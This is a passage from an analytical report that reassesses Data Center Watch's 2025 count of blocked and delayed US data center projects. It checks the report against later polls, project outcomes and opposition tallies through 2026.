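| Approved, with no confirmed opening | Midlothian, Fort Worth, Alexandria, Santa Clara | 4 | $4.0 billion |
| Unresolved | Culpeper, King George, Warrenton, Burns Harbor, Manassas | 5 | $18.0 billion |

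The $18 billion total for the unresolved group is too low because it excludes the three projects with no stated value. Calling a project "stopped" is a judgment about the proposal as it stood. Any of these developers could come back, although that is unlikely at the Digital Gateway, where both developers have publicly given up.

Four of the six projects listed as blocked still count as stopped, but the two that came back in another form account for $14.5 billion of the $17.8 billion in blocked projects. Both developers had announced their new plans by February 2025, so readers of the report could already see that "blocked" often meant a project had lost its site or design.

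The "delayed" label was a poor guide to how a dispute would end, though Data Center Watch never offered its labels as forecasts. Of the ten delayed projects, one is dead, four have their main local approvals and five are unresolved. The dead project, the Digital Gateway, was the largest of the ten. Moving it to the blocked column would change the headline figures from $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed to about $42 billion blocked and $22 billion delayed.

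Even without Tract's $14 billion, opponents have therefore stopped more investment than the 2025 report attributed to them. Nearly all of that investment was in Prince William County. Without the Digital Gateway, the total is $3.3 billion.

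## Were the report's conclusions about the opposition right?

Data Center Watch concluded that opposition to data centers was widespread, that it came from both parties, that Americans supported data centers in general but not near their homes, and that other states would follow Virginia. The claim about public opinion relied on a weak survey that didn't quite support it. The other three conclusions have held up fairly well, though the numbers behind them are less reliable than they look.

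### Scale

Data Center Watch counted 142 activist groups, 42 of them in Virginia. It divided them into grassroots groups and formal organizations. Grassroots groups are small, have no legal structure and usually form around a single project. Their members organize on social media, write letters and speak at public meetings. Formal organizations include local chapters of national bodies such as the Sierra Club, established civic groups such as Friends of the Columbia Gorge in Oregon, and coalitions created to fight data centers. They often have full-time staff and can afford lawsuits.

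Data Center Watch counted a few neighbors with a Facebook page as one group, the same as a Sierra Club chapter, so its total of 142 groups gives little idea of how many people were involved. It also defined opposition broadly, to include attempts to stop data centers or the transmission lines that supply them, and campaigns for tighter zoning, new rules or higher taxes. It included groups that oppose new power plants, because their work "could indirectly hinder data center expansion". Some of those groups may have had no opinion about data centers, and Data Center Watch didn't say how many of the 142 they made up.

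Data Center Watch may have double counted some of the 42 opposition groups it reported in Virginia. The state's Data Center Reform Coalition had 41 member organizations, so counting the coalition as well as its members would give 42. The match could be a coincidence, but if Data Center Watch did count this way, one alliance made up more than a quarter of the national total.

Data Center Watch must have missed some opposition groups in the 22 states it didn't search, but probably not many, because the hyperscalers had no large projects planned there.

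Data Center Watch also found more than 23 online petitions with over 31,000 signatures since 2022. It called them a "rough measure" of opposition, which is fair, since people can sign without living near the site. A single popular petition can also dominate the total. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) describes one against a project in Tennessee that drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, about 16 times as many as all the petitions in the original report combined.

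### Both parties

Data Center Watch measured the politics of the opposition by reviewing public statements by elected officials in districts where a large data center was under consideration. Of the officials who opposed the projects, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats.

Data Center Watch gave only the percentages, not the number of politicians. If there were 20, the split was 11 Republicans to 9 Democrats, and replacing one Republican with a Democrat would have made it even. The report also left out the party balance of officials in those districts, so readers can't tell which party's officials were more likely to object. If 70 percent of the officials were Republicans, a Republican would have been only about half as likely as a Democrat to oppose a project. The real balance is unknown, but Data Center Watch did note that large projects tend to be in red states.

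Polls of the public are better evidence, and they show that the opposition is bipartisan but stronger among Democrats. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a March 2026 survey, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed a local data center, but 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a similar gap that summer, with 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed. The Republican majority among the politicians probably reflects who holds office in the places where developers want to build.

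Republican areas have stopped projects. A review by Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, found that most of the cancellations in 2025 were in red states, according to Gizmodo. Data Center Watch had described conservatives as more worried about tax breaks, the left as more worried about the environment, and both as concerned about the power grid. Data Center Watch's lead analyst, Miquel Vila, later gave a longer list of Republican objections in *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), which included secrecy around projects, property values, utility rates and the changing identity of an area.

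The issue could still become more partisan. In a 2026 POLITICO poll reported by E&E News, people's views shifted noticeably when the question linked data centers to President Trump. In the November 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and the answers leaned heavily toward Democrats, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. But the issues voters call important don't always change how they vote, and two months earlier, Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, had found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

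### Public opinion

Data Center Watch wrote that "a majority of Americans support data center construction in the abstract" while most are skeptical of local projects. For this claim, its PDF links to a survey commissioned by HostingAdvice.com, a website about web hosting. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Bridging the Divide*, 93 percent of respondents supported AI data centers nationally, but only 35 percent would vote to approve one in their own town.

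In the survey, about 35 percent of people supported a local project, 42 percent were undecided, and about 23 percent were opposed. The claim that most people were skeptical is true only if "skeptical" includes the undecided. The survey also covered just 16 states, all of them targets for data center expansion, so it doesn't represent Americans in general.

Public opinion seems to have been fairly open for some time after that. In a November 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 people, 40 percent supported a data center in their area and 32 percent opposed it (Axios, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that in January 2026 a quarter of adults had heard nothing at all about data centers. Later polls found much more negative views.

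| Poll | Date | Support a local data center | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HostingAdvice | By spring 2025 | 35% | About 23% |
| YouGov | November 2025 | 40% | 32% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | About 25% | 71% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 14% | 61% |

These polls don't form a single trend, because Annenberg and Gallup polled at almost the same time but found levels of opposition 22 points apart. Much of that gap probably comes from the answer choices. In Annenberg's summer poll, 25 percent chose neither support nor opposition, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. The most reliable evidence of a change comes from Annenberg's own surveys, where opposition rose 12 points in about four months while respondents' views of AI in general barely changed.

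In the same March survey, Gallup found that 53 percent of respondents opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, 18 points lower than the share who opposed a data center.

Age patterns also differ between the surveys and may have changed over time. In HostingAdvice's survey, 50 percent of people aged 18 to 25 supported a local data center, compared with 30 percent of those over 60. In Annenberg's summer poll, adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70 percent.

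So Data Center Watch was right about local opinion, but early. Its other claim, that Americans like data centers in the abstract, holds up less well now. The POLITICO poll still found a majority in favor of building them in the United States, but a 2026 Caltech survey found that 52 percent supported a ban at the national, state or county level. No recent poll has found anything close to 93 percent. Opposition has also spread beyond people with a project nearby. A survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners found it nationwide, although only 8 percent of people said they lived near a data center (Bove, 2026).

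### Would other states follow Virginia?

Data Center Watch predicted that opposition elsewhere was "likely to follow the same pattern seen in Virginia" as construction spread. Dozens of local groups had formed there, and in 2023 environmental, conservation and homeowners' organizations set up the Data Center Reform Coalition to coordinate them. Candidates for local, state and federal office took positions on data centers, and legislators introduced bills to restrict them.

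Much of this has since happened elsewhere. According to Data Center Watch, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states had proposals for statewide moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium, and New York passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. Rogelberg also mentions a coalition of 500 groups, backed by Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, which is much larger than Virginia's 41-member coalition.

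Voters in other states can now decide on data centers directly, too. Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures on data centers that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle. They cover issues such as zoning, noise, water use and whether new projects need voters' approval.

The forecast was less accurate about the order of events. Northern Virginia had data centers for years before the opposition became organized, but many other places have acted before a developer applied. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed one through 2031 because of its limited water supply, also with no specific project under consideration. Rogelberg quotes Data Center Watch as finding that in some towns "the mere rumor of a data center was enough" to set off organized resistance. Vila thought hearings were more heated in rural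 areas, where residents had little experience with such projects, than in established markets.

Opponents have also found tools that played little part in the Virginia disputes. In April 2026 the water and sewer authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, paused service approvals for data centers for a year. The pause affected a facility planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, as Fortune (2026) reported.

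Organized opposition often loses, however. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune.

Aldrich, a professor quoted in Northeastern University's *The Rising Cost of Data Center Pushback*, argues that developers who meet organized resistance relocate rather than stop building. Tract did this near Phoenix.

### The later counts

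Data Center Watch has kept counting blocked and delayed projects since the $64 billion report. Its most recent report, released in September 2026, covers the second quarter of that year.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Groups at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
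| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The rows overlap because the 2025 total includes the second quarter. That total is a little uncertain, since Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion on the same page.

Opposition clearly grew, but not steadily. Of the $156 billion in projects disrupted in 2025, $98 billion came in the second quarter, leaving about $58 billion for the other three quarters combined. The quarterly total then jumped to $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by almost half in the second. Data Center Watch had called the first-quarter surge "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike", which was a strong conclusion to draw from three months of data. The second quarter of 2026 still had more than twice as many disrupted projects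 as the same quarter a year earlier, though they were worth less in total.

The number of groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then rose by only ten. Vila said that new groups were still emerging, so perhaps others had become inactive. The earlier jump may have come partly from a more thorough search.

The search has certainly widened. The original report covered 28 states, but by the end of 2025 the project had found groups in 42, so its researchers must have looked in at least 14 more. By March 2026 they had found groups in every state but Hawaii. Their definition of a group may also have changed. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*, its update on the second quarter of 2025, distinguishes the 53 groups active that quarter from a total of 188, while the later figures are for "active" groups.

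The average project has also become smaller, falling from $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to about $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Opponents may be taking on smaller projects, or the researchers may be recording disputes they would once have missed. The full project lists would help to settle this, but they are no longer free. The free summaries also don't make clear whether a project delayed in two quarters is counted twice, so the quarterly totals shouldn't be added together.

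The upward trend also appears in Heatmap's narrower count, which found two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, as cited in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). But the totals differ widely between trackers. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) found 46 projects stalled, blocked or withdrawn between January 2024 and May 2026, fewer than Data Center Watch found in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

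Johnson (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that Relae, the climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Their combined value was $64 billion, according to McLaren (2026) in *Data center cancellations double*. Both numbers coincidentally match those in Data Center Watch's original report. Most of the 16 projects in that report were only delayed, whereas Relae's 16 were all stopped within three months, seven by formal denials, four by zoning bans and five by withdrawals.

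### Did the opposition derail the boom?

The U.S. data center boom has so far continued despite the local activism that, according to the $64 billion report's subtitle, "threatens to derail" it. Developers started $72.5 billion of data center construction in 2025 and $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026). Indiana and Michigan, where opponents have been active, each had more than $10 billion of new starts in those six months, and Virginia had slightly less.

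Construction starts measure building work about to begin, while Data Center Watch's values can include computers and decades of later phases, so dividing one total by the other would not show that opponents stop more than developers build. Many of the projects that broke ground in 2026 also got their permits before opposition reached its current level. Construction might have grown even faster without opposition.

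Developers treat the risk of local opposition as real. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among the risks in an October 2025 securities filing. The article also describes developers who were considering selling their sites once they had secured power, because they feared losing a zoning fight.

### How others used the figures

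Data Center Watch wrote "blocked or delayed", but news coverage often left out "or delayed". The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* omits it from the headline but includes it in the article. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* describes the projects as "successfully blocked". This changes the meaning substantially, because delayed projects accounted for most of the money in the original report.

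Companies that serve the data center industry have used the report as a warning. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* presents community opposition as the industry's biggest financial risk. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* wrongly attributes the $64 billion to 54 local moratoriums. The figure comes from 16 disputes over individual projects.

Campaigners have used the later totals as encouragement. A Florida site's *Communities are blocking $156 billion in data centers* (2026) tells readers that "Every letter matters more than you think". The same numbers can lead a developer to buy risk analysis and a resident to write to the county board, which helps explain why the numbers have spread so widely.
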